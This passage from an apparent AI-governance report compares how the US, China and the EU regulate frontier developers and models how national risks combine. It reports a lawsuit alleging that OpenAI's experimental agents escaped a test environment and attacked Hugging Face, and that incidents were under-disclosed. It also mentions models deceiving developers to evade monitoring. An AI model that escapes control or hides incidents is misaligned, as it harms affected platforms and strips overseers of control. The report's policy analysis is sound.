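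Legal claims do not guarantee control. Richardson and colleagues note that the outcome depends on each government's ability to enforce its claim, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the states involved. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) make a similar point about the wider AI industry, warning that neither having a company's headquarters nor hosting its operations is enough to establish government control. They count the two kinds of link separately. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one involves operations in Switzerland. Vietnam has the reverse pattern, with one position through its own companies and four on its territory.

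### Chip suppliers and developers

If hosts were determined by who supplies the chips, the United States would host nearly all of them. Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the world's AI compute and that Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. Taiwan would also count as a host, because TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip there.

A chip supplier's government can block the next shipment, which gives it valuable leverage. But this is a poor substitute for authority over a developer, because once the chips are installed, the government normally has no say in which models are trained on them or what tests those models must pass. A score of frontier governance should therefore not include Taiwan on the basis of its chip factories, however important Taiwan is to the industry.

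The developer's home country is the best starting point, because it has the most direct power over decisions to train and release. Tests based on where the chips are or who owns them often misidentify who makes those decisions. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon. This doesn't change the result for the United States, because those companies are American too. But a Chinese developer can rent chips from an American cloud company in a third country, which American export rules generally allowed as of April 2026, subject to some restrictions on users and uses. Both tests would then leave China out, even though Chinese officials could tell the developer what to do with the finished model.

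The other two tests still matter if a developer's own government does nothing, because the state where the chips are located and the state whose company operates them are the next best placed to act. A score could list both states as secondary hosts and record what each can do.

### Compute that frontier developers do not use

Another weakness of weighting by compute is that most compute probably isn't used by frontier developers. Epoch AI's best guess is that the five with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic probably more than 1 million and xAI perhaps 600,000 to 700,000. Together these three had roughly 20% to 30% of the chips then in operation, depending on how long new chips take to install. The divisions at Google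 and Meta may have had another 15%. Epoch AI describes these estimates as more tentative than its usual work.

Much of the remaining computing capacity runs other companies' language models, image generators, scientific software and the systems that choose social media posts and advertisements. Meta's chips count towards the American weight whether they are used to train a frontier model or to choose posts for Instagram. A country could therefore gain weight in the average by hosting many chips that choose posts, without gaining any influence over the training of frontier models.

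A country's share of compute could become a much better guide to its share of frontier development if a few leading developers came to hold most of the world's compute. OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute each year, while the world's stock has roughly tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total and their compute kept growing that much faster than the world's, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, and the chip industry might not be able to supply that much compute so quickly.

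A country's share of compute would still be a poor guide to how close its developers are to the frontier. China has about 10% of the compute, but its best models are only months behind the American ones. A weight of 12% for China is reasonable as a measure of how much computing its rules could cover, but it could be far too low as a measure of how much those rules matter to everyone else.

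## The case that the least regulated leading state sets the risk

Some people reject weighted averages as well as simple ones. They treat frontier AI as a weakest-link risk, which means its size depends on the least careful participant. If an American developer loses control of a model that can copy itself across the internet, strict rules in Beijing will not protect people in Shanghai. On this view, the 80/20 pair should score 20, however much compute each state hosts.

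The argument starts from the fact that AI harms cross borders. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for AI treaties and lists this among the main reasons researchers give for preferring international agreements to domestic rules. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that individual countries struggle to constrain AI but cannot escape its effects.

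But harm can cross borders without the least regulated country setting the risk. Carbon dioxide spreads around the whole planet, yet the climate responds to total emissions, so a large cut by one country helps even if its neighbour does nothing. An argument that the least regulated leading state sets the risk therefore has to show how countries' efforts combine, as well as that the harm crosses borders.

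### Sums, minimums and maximums

Economists study this problem as part of the theory of public goods. A public good benefits everyone, including people who contributed nothing, and one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else. This tempts people to free-ride by leaving the effort to others. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions to a public good can combine in several ways. Let x<sub>i</sub> be the effort of participant i, and X the amount of the good that everyone receives.

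Some goods depend on total effort:

X = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + … + x<sub>n</sub>

Cutting greenhouse gases is the standard example. Anomaly (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?* by the economist Scott Barrett (2007), notes that the world could easily slow climate change without help from Monaco and Montenegro, because they emit so little. Barrett's book has a chapter on each of the three forms.

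A weakest-link good depends on the smallest effort:

X = min(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>)

Barrett uses smallpox eradication as an example in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). If a single country fails to eliminate the disease, the virus still exists in nature and the whole effort fails.

A best-shot good depends on the largest effort:

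X = max(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …, x<sub>n</sub>)

The March of Dimes, an American charity, paid for the research behind both main polio vaccines, which are now used around the world. Repeating the research in a second country would have added very little.

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the same three forms with a city under siege. The city's safety may depend on the total work put into its wall, the height of the wall's lowest point, or, if there are several walls, the height of the highest one.

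Many real cases lie in between. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original article, gives a formula for those between the sum and the minimum. It ranks the contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight:

X = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>x<sub>n</sub>

If smaller contributions get larger weights, the smallest counts most but the others still count. Todd Sandler and other economists call such cases "weaker-link" goods. With weights of 0.75 on the lower score and 0.25 on the higher, scores of 20 and 80 combine to 35, compared with an average of 50 and a minimum of 20. The largest weight goes to whichever country has the lowest score, whereas compute weights are tied to particular countries.

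A minimum also depends on which countries it includes. Eradicating smallpox required every country, but the lowest score among 135 countries would be useless as a measure of frontier AI, because it would probably belong to a state with no frontier developer. The weakest-link argument makes sense only for the leading states, whose developers could cause the harm. A third leading state would probably increase the risk. Varian shows that adding participants makes weakest-link systems less reliable, although it makes systems that depend on total effort more reliable. A larger weakest-link group is more likely to include someone who finds taking care very burdensome.

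### Accidents, thefts and attacks

Protection from everyday AI harms, such as faulty welfare decisions, is closest to a sum across countries, because each country that adds safeguards increases the number of people protected. It is doubtful that such protection is a global public good. Barrett argues that protecting human rights is a global public good because people everywhere sympathise with the victims of abuse. Anomaly replies that, if outsiders are harmed by knowing about the abuse, covering up a massacre would be as good as preventing it. A simpler view is that each country's protections mostly serve its own residents, so an average suits these harms.

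Loss of control of a model is different because one accident could be enough to harm everyone. Even then, the least careful state is not the only one that matters, because nobody chooses where an accident will happen. If two states each have careless developers, control could fail in either, and strict rules in one make a failure there less likely. That lowers the overall chance of an accident, so each state's rules retain some value.

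The risk that model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run it) will be stolen comes much closer to being set by the weakest developer, because a spy agency that wants a frontier model can attack whichever developer has the worst security. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that one company's strong security gives limited protection if competitors deploy vulnerable systems that bad actors can exploit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, adds that a developer that protects its weights puts itself at a direct competitive disadvantage, while society at large gets the safety benefits.

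The same logic applies to someone who wants help making a pathogen. If one model refuses and an equally capable one answers, the attacker will use the second, and the safeguards on the first will achieve almost nothing. A lax developer makes this even easier if it publishes its model's weights. Barrett similarly classes defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, because a pathogen released in one country threatens all the others. He expects governments to spend too little on prevention, since each gets only a fraction of the global benefit and can't rely on the others. He expects them to spend more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

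"Equally capable" is an important condition. If only the American model can give useful help with a pathogen, American rules determine the risk until a Chinese model catches up. Leading Chinese systems are only months behind, but that might be enough time to prepare some defences, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

Safety research comes closest to a best-shot good. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect deception in a model and publishes it, every developer can use the method. According to Barrett, such a good needs no cooperation if the country that gains most would benefit by more than the full cost of supplying it. That country then has reason to pay for all of it, as the United States did with polio vaccines. If the cost is greater than that country's benefit but smaller than all countries' combined benefit, they have to share the cost, as European states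 did when they founded the physics laboratory CERN. A leading AI state would probably meet the first condition for much safety research, because its developers' mistakes affect its own citizens.

However, a discovery protects people only where developers apply it. One successful effort was enough to produce the polio vaccine (a best-shot good), but eradicating polio depends on the countries that do the least (a weakest-link good), and it remains unfinished decades later. A method for controlling advanced models could likewise go partly unused if one leading state requires it and the other lets developers skip it to save money.

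### Two leading states with a 1% or 10% yearly risk

A worked example shows how much depends on the difference between combined probabilities and a strict minimum. The numbers are hypothetical. Suppose that a leading state with strict rules has a 1% chance each year of causing a global catastrophe, and one without such rules has a 10% chance. If the two chances, p and q, are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

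1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

With one state regulated, the total risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.90, or 10.9%. Under a strict weakest-link rule, the total is the larger of p and q. The last column again uses independent chances, but with the state further behind a fifth as dangerous, so its risk is 2% if unregulated and 0.2% if regulated.

| States with strict rules | Independent chances | Strict weakest link | Independent, state behind a fifth as dangerous |
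|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.0% | 1% | 1.2% |
| Only the state in front | 10.9% | 10% | 3.0% |
| Only the state behind | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Neither | 19.0% | 10% | 11.8% |

If the two leading states are equally dangerous and their risks are independent, regulation in one lowers the total risk from 19% to 10.9%, a 43% reduction, even if the other does nothing. Under the strict rule that the least regulated state sets the risk, the same regulation would not reduce it at all.

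The strict rule amounts to assuming that the careful state would have a catastrophe only in years when the careless state has one too. Some overlap is plausible because developers in both countries train models in similar ways, so a hidden flaw in a common method could cause trouble in both at about the same time. Complete overlap is hard to believe for accidents, although the assumption is reasonable for an attacker who always picks the weaker target.

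However much the two risks overlap, the total chance can't be less than the larger of the two or more than their sum. With one state regulated, it must be between 10% and 11%. With neither regulated, it could be from 10% to 20%. The two camps therefore nearly agree on the danger when one state regulates, but disagree about how much greater it would be if neither did, and so about how much the one state's rules reduce it.

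The weakest-link view is stronger over longer periods. If the yearly chances stay constant and independent, the risk of a catastrophe over five years is 65% with neither state regulated, 44% with one and just under 10% with both. Regulating only one state therefore removes about a third of the five-year risk. Over twenty years the figures are about 99%, 90% and 33%, so regulating only one state makes little difference to whether a catastrophe happens, though it does tend to delay one. The average wait is about five years with neither state regulated, nine with one and fifty with both.

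Researchers could use the four extra years to make models safer, in which case the yearly chances would fall and the twenty-year figures would be too pessimistic. But even the "strict" rules in this example are not very safe. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. The risk with two regulated leaders is only just below that.

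The last column is the hardest to reconcile with scoring the world by its least regulated leading state. If the trailing state is a fifth as dangerous as the front-runner, rules in the front-runner alone remove 75% of the yearly risk, while rules in the trailing state alone remove 14%. A global score set to the lower of the two states' governance scores would be 20 in both cases.

Nobody knows whether a fifth is close to right. The leading state may pose more danger because it is the first to train models with abilities that nobody has tested before. But a state only months behind will soon have models with the same abilities, and its developers may cut corners to catch up. If the danger depends mainly on what a model can do, a short lag delays the risk from the second state without reducing it much, and the first column is the better guide.

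### Shared responsibility and the accountability of leading states

If one careless leading state can endanger everyone, every country has an interest in how that state regulates AI, but it is less obvious that every country shares responsibility for the result. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question. Its 16 authors include researchers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Tsinghua University in Beijing.

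They apply all three forms to AI safety. Common standards for safety assessment need contributions from many participants, unsafe development in any one place could create risks for all, and a breakthrough in verifying how models behave could benefit everyone. They advise against seeking an international agreement on a safety measure that individual organisations can adopt by themselves, or pressing individual firms to adopt one that works only when countries coordinate, because either would waste effort.

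Blomquist and colleagues' main reservation about calling AI safety a global public good is political. They think it reasonable to hold advanced AI developers and leading states responsible for safety, and they warn that the label could dilute this accountability. For example, a leading state that wanted to avoid a burdensome rule could say that safety is a task for all nations and that it is waiting for the others to act. Blomquist and colleagues recommend broad cooperation, with safety measures often starting at national or regional level, but without reducing the leading states' responsibilities.

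The worked example supports their point about accountability. All of its risk comes from two states, so no other country can lower the 10.9% by regulating its own developers. Other countries would have to influence the two leaders, for instance through their markets or diplomacy. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that countries that have advanced AI but are not part of the rivalry could act as "safety entrepreneurs", but concede that the states with the most advanced AI are currently competing.

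Their treatment of the weakest link is less convincing. They suggest prioritising basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where AI is developed or deployed, and compare this to disease surveillance. Disease surveillance has to cover the world because an outbreak can start almost anywhere, whereas a frontier training run can't, because it needs an enormous data centre and a specialised developer. Better monitoring in fifty countries that only use AI would help with everyday harms, but it wouldn't strengthen regulation in the least regulated leading state.

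The usual remedy for a weak link is outside aid, which may not work for AI regulation. In the smallpox campaign, Barrett explains, some poor countries could not afford to eliminate the disease, so richer ones helped to pay. The outside assistance came to about $100 million in total, and eradication saved the world an estimated $1.35 billion a year. A leading AI state that regulates weakly has plenty of money and expertise but lacks the will to regulate, which foreign aid is unlikely to supply.

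Past treaties also suggest that countries can share a problem without becoming less responsible for it. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, brought in nearly every country but treated them differently. Industrial countries compensated developing ones for the extra costs of complying, and countries that stayed out faced trade restrictions. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change assigned responsibility more narrowly, placing its emission limits on 38 wealthy countries. The United States declined to ratify it, and the treaty gave the others little reason to comply. Anomaly adds that substitutes for the ozone-damaging chemicals were fairly cheap, while alternatives to fossil fuels were not. The cost of acting may therefore matter more than whether governments describe a problem as belonging to every country or only to a few.

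Blomquist and colleagues also suggest, more hopefully, that leading states may form a "privileged group", with enough resources and enough at stake to provide a public good whatever others do. Whether this applies depends on how the risks combine. In Varian's model of a strict weakest link, no participant gains by making more effort than the least careful one. A government that believed in the strict rule would therefore see no benefit in regulating ahead of its rival, but it would have good reason to follow if the rival went first. This is consistent with the experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989), which supported the prediction that people free-ride least on weakest-link goods.

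If the risks from each state are independent, a leading state has a reason to regulate first. In the worked example, its rules lower the danger to its own citizens by 8.1 percentage points even if its rival never regulates. The rival would then have slightly more to gain from regulating, because its rules would lower the risk by a further 8.9 points.

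## How far American, Chinese and European rules for frontier AI differ

As of December 2026, the United States and China do not closely match the worked example above, which assumes that one leading state regulates strictly while its rival does little. The US federal government requires very little of frontier developers, but three states have passed laws written specifically for them. In China, a company needs official clearance before offering a chatbot to the public, but the checks mainly concern the content of the chatbot's answers. The European Union has the most extensive written rules of the three, but very little frontier development takes place there.

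### Voluntary arrangements at federal level

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute. The closest thing to a federal duty on frontier developers was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Prabhakar and colleagues explain that the order used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make certain developers report training and safety information to the government.

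The AI Action Plan that followed in July 2025 lists more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure, government adoption and international policy. The government still has a body that evaluates advanced models, the AI Safety Institute, which has been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The main federal guidance on managing AI risks is voluntary unless another rule or contract makes it binding.

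According to Caixin Global, a Chinese business news outlet, Washington relies on voluntary cooperation with frontier developers on cybersecurity and avoids the filing, licensing and pre-release approval that China uses. Of the four parts of governance strength, this approach earns credit only for coverage, because it involves the right companies. A developer may cooperate because it wants government contracts or fears a stricter law, but it can stop when those reasons weaken, and no official can fine it for stopping.

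### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came into force in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws, reproduces the full text. The act defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most duties fall only on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million. A start-up with billions from investors but few sales would be exempt from most of these duties, however capable its model.

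The law deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. There must be a foreseeable risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
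- by evading the control of its developer or user.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". It must explain in the framework how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages models that only its own staff use. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

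Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities.

SB 53 lets each developer write its own standard, without setting a maximum level of risk or letting an official stop a release. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its standard but not for choosing a low one, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its promises modest. Publication somewhat weakens that incentive, because employees, journalists and rivals can compare standards, and a developer that materially changes its own must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

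The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones must report incidents but face no fine under that clause if they don't.

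### The New York and Illinois laws

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The law firm Davis Polk describes two tiers of duties much like California's. All frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents to the state's Department of Financial Services, and large ones must also publish and follow a framework. The trade news site The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that developers have 72 hours to report an incident and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

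A new office in the department will administer the Act. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), this office can also make rules, whereas California's law allows rulemaking only on a few narrow matters. The duties in New York's law could therefore become more specific without another vote in the legislature.

On July 6, 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. It is the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) mentions rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most of the act's other provisions follow the California and New York laws.

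The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit duties begin only in January 2028. The audits may also share the main weakness of the frameworks. If auditors only check whether a company kept its promises, the company can pass even if those promises are inadequate.

All three laws depend on a threshold that will soon cover many more models. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports a handful of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2026 and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

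### Why state laws count towards the American value

A score for the United States should include these state laws even though Congress did not pass them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in California, so the state's courts have jurisdiction over them. The laws also apply to developers based elsewhere who sell in these states. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that the New York Act covers models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in the state, and Crowell concludes that a developer is covered if it makes a model accessible to users in any of the three states. A company could avoid the laws only by leaving some of the country's richest markets. Davis Wright Tremaine calls their combined effect a de facto national standard.

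The state laws are less secure than a federal statute would be. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one, and under its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. A single act of Congress could therefore remove most of the binding American rules for frontier developers, even without replacing them.

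### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

One of the two public tests of the American rules so far came in February 2026, when a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in breach of its own safety commitments. Fortune (2026) reported that a violation could cost the company millions of dollars, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied. Private groups cannot sue the company under SB 53.

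The more serious test began on November 16, 2026, when California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) concerns a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

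OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company points to the technical reports it has published and the safeguards it has added since July.

The suit rests on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply to any business. SB 53, though written for frontier AI, may not have required OpenAI even to report the attack, one of the clearest losses of control on record. The law counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state could still argue that OpenAI had broken its own published framework.

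The penalties under the older law are also small, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The total would be far higher if the court instead counted one violation for every customer who relied on a misleading statement. The state also wants OpenAI to hand over profits from the alleged violations, and it is seeking a court order to change the company's testing practices. The order would probably matter most, because it would control how OpenAI runs future experiments.

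The case also shows how much regulators depend on the companies they oversee. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents, Xinhua reports. The Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages, and would not describe the full set of incidents. Fifteen states have also jointly demanded answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. None of this amounts to a judgment against OpenAI, but it is enforcement activity, and all of it comes from the states.

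### China's clearance of public AI services

China also lacks a single national AI law. It regulates through narrower instruments, which officials can add quickly as new products appear. It introduced rules on synthetic media in 2022 and measures on generative AI in 2023. It also has rules for recommendation algorithms and for anthropomorphic services, such as companion chatbots. Caixin Global reports that Xue Lan of Tsinghua University calls this approach "agile governance". Prabhakar and colleagues see a drawback in it, because the duties are spread over so many documents that it is hard to tell where the regime ends.

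The 2023 measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. This filing works much like a licence, because a company cannot lawfully launch the service without it. Providers also have duties on training data, user protection and the content their models produce.

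Since September 2025, China has required providers to label certain synthetic content with both explicit labels, which people can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are data inside the file that software can read. Amendments to its Cybersecurity Law added provisions on AI in January 2026.

These rules bind the companies that build China's leading models nationwide. Requiring clearance before launch makes enforcement easier. Californian officials have to discover a violation and then prove it in court, but a Chinese regulator can withhold clearance, and the company cannot lawfully launch its product until it satisfies the regulator.

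It is harder to tell how strictly officials use this power. Prabhakar and colleagues note that information about enforcement in China is more public in some sectors than in others. If a regulator quietly sends a model back for changes, outsiders will probably never hear about it. A lack of reported penalties could mean that companies comply, that officials are lenient or that they settle disputes in private.

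### Content control and catastrophic-risk control

Chinese security assessments are meant to control content, meaning what a model may tell or show its users, while Californian risk assessments are meant to control catastrophic risk, meaning what a model could do, or help someone do, that would kill many people or cause enormous damage. Because the two sound alike, an index could easily give both China and the United States a point for "assessment before release".

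Content rules and rules on catastrophic risk overlap in some cases. Both call for a refusal if a user asks for instructions to make a nerve agent. They differ when a model criticises a political leader, which may break Chinese content rules but poses no catastrophic risk. They also differ when a model acts instead of answering. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not showing anyone objectionable text, so checking a chatbot's answers would probably not have revealed the danger.

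The rules also differ in when they begin to apply. The 2023 measures exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so a developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally for months before the measures applied. SB 53 covers this period, at least on paper, because the framework it requires must address internal use, including models that get around oversight.

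China's system is still relevant to catastrophic risk. The government already makes developers pass an assessment before launch, and it could add tests for whether a model helps with weapons or resists shutdown. American federal officials would first need a new law to require such tests. Caixin Global lists the spread of advanced models, cyberattacks and misuse by non-state groups among the concerns that Beijing shares with Washington. China seems to be aware of these dangers but to have few binding rules on them.

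According to the commentary in Caixin Global, China's tools are effective against malicious use and technical failures but weaker on wider effects such as job losses. Their effectiveness is plausible for fraud and fake videos, because labels and content requirements directly address those harms. It is much less certain for loss of control, which labels do nothing to prevent.

China does more than the United States at national level to control everyday content. California's SB 53 does not cover harms below its threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, such as the deception of one person by a cloned voice. It also excludes risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

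### European duties on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act is a binding law that entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Every provider must document its model, give information to companies that build products on it, and comply with copyright law.

The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Providers must test these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. They can follow a voluntary code of practice as one way to show that they comply.

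These EU duties go further than California's in one respect. A developer in California must follow whatever framework it has written, but a provider in the EU must reduce the risk, and the regulator can judge whether it has done enough.

The European Commission enforces the Act through its AI Office. It can demand documents, test a model and require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum is €600 million, hundreds of times California's cap for one violation. But the Act allowed these fines only from August 2026, so they have hardly had time to change anyone's behaviour.

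The EU has delayed part of its AI Act, but not the separate duties on general-purpose models, which include frontier models. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 27, 2026, postponed duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). "High-risk" here mostly describes uses, such as sorting job applications. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, control data quality and arrange human oversight, so the delay matters to job applicants. It might also lower a single European score, even though the rules for frontier developers did not change.

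Europe's main weakness is having few frontier developers to regulate. Mistral AI, its best-known developer, falls below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, although it may well exceed the EU's lower one. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The EU therefore has to rely mainly on its power over sales to Europeans.

### A scoring framework that leaves compute out

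Prabhakar and colleagues designed their August 2026 framework to compare national rules without rewarding countries for the size of their AI industries. It covers China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and includes the EU as a supranational body for comparison. Unlike the AGILE and Fudan indexes, it gives no points for data centres, and it uses each country's compute, economy and workforce only as background.

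An evaluator starts by listing every official document in force or adopted by a fixed date, so that nobody can add a document later to raise a low score. The framework's 25 criteria divide into narrower sub-criteria, and the evaluator marks each of these from 1 to 5. A 1 means a proper search found no relevant provision. A 2 means a document mentions the issue without a specific commitment, and a 3 means a provision is concrete but incomplete. A 5 requires detail on who must act and how. The evaluator must cite the provision behind every mark.

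If the documents are unavailable or nobody can translate them reliably, the evaluator marks the item "not scorable" and leaves it out of the average. Without that option, a country could score badly just because its rules are hard for foreigners to read, which is a risk when outsiders assess China.

The overall score is a weighted average:

S = Σ (category weight × criterion weight × sub-criterion weight × mark)

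The weights at each level are equal by default, so whether a rule is legally binding has little effect on the overall score. Prabhakar and colleagues illustrate their method by marking the legal status of a few instruments, giving 5 to the EU and South Korean statutes and 2 to Singapore's non-binding framework. Legal status is one of at least four sub-criteria of enforceability, which is one of six criteria in one of the five categories. Its weight is therefore at most 1/5 × 1/6 × 1/4, or 1/120 of the total. Turning a voluntary framework into a statute would raise the mark for legal status from 2 to 5, but would raise the overall score by no more than 0.025 on the five-point scale.

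Other marks would probably rise too, because a new statute usually brings penalties and a responsible authority. But the default total is not a good measure of how far a state constrains frontier developers. Prabhakar and colleagues allow different weights for narrower questions, and suggest that a study of advanced models could emphasise testing and intervention. Researchers must choose the weights before scoring and also report the default result.

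Prabhakar and colleagues have not yet used the framework to rank jurisdictions, and they publish no total score for any of them. They want several evaluators to score the same documents independently before anyone relies on small differences in scores. Their findings describe differences in approach. The EU and South Korea have each based their system on a comprehensive AI statute, while the United Kingdom asks existing regulators to apply common principles and India combines data protection law with development programmes. For general-purpose models, the EU created specific duties, whereas the American federal government relied on evaluation and procurement.

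The framework excludes state law unless the evaluator declares a different scope in advance. The choice of scope could decide the result for the United States, because the default leaves out SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audits, which are the strongest American rules for frontier developers. Leaving them out may be right for a study of what national governments do, but it would badly understate the duties that OpenAI and Anthropic have.

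### Who is strictest depends on the part measured

Governance of frontier AI is clearly unequal between the two leading states, China and the United States, but neither is ahead on everything. China has stronger rules requiring official checks before companies release chatbots, while the United States has stronger rules against a laboratory losing control of an unreleased model, provided that state laws count. The EU leads on written duties and potential fines, but these help only to the extent that foreign developers follow its rules.

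The order in some rows is a matter of judgement. China's rules bind companies nationwide, as the EU's do, and the EU ranks first on binding force only because its main instrument is a full statute. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the United States would lose its lead on internal use and probably come last on catastrophic risk.

| Part measured | Order, strictest first | Main reason |
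|---|---|---|
| Binding force across the whole territory | EU, China, United States | The binding American rules for frontier developers are state laws |
| Coverage of models used only inside the company | United States, then EU and China about level | SB 53 covers internal use, while the EU and China largely exempt work before release |
| Duties to reduce catastrophic risk | EU, United States, China | EU officials can judge whether a developer has done enough, while American developers set their own standards and Chinese rules focus on content |
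| Control before public release | China, EU, United States | Chinese providers need clearance before they launch |
| Enforcement on the public record | United States, then no clear order | California has sued OpenAI, Chinese records are patchy and the EU's power to fine is new |

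## What happens when only one leading state regulates

Regulation is asymmetric when one leading state constrains its frontier AI developers and another does not. American and Chinese rules for frontier AI already differ, and a strict new law in either country could widen the gap. Opponents of such a law usually argue that it would let a less careful rival take the lead. Supporters usually reply that good rules slow development only a little and that racing brings no lasting lead anyway.

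*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes an objection that often comes up in conversations about AI safety. The argument is that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. The weak step is the claim that America can't slow down alone, because a country that is ahead can do so for as long as its lead lasts. The dispute is therefore partly about how long America's lead would last.

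### The slowdown debate of 2026

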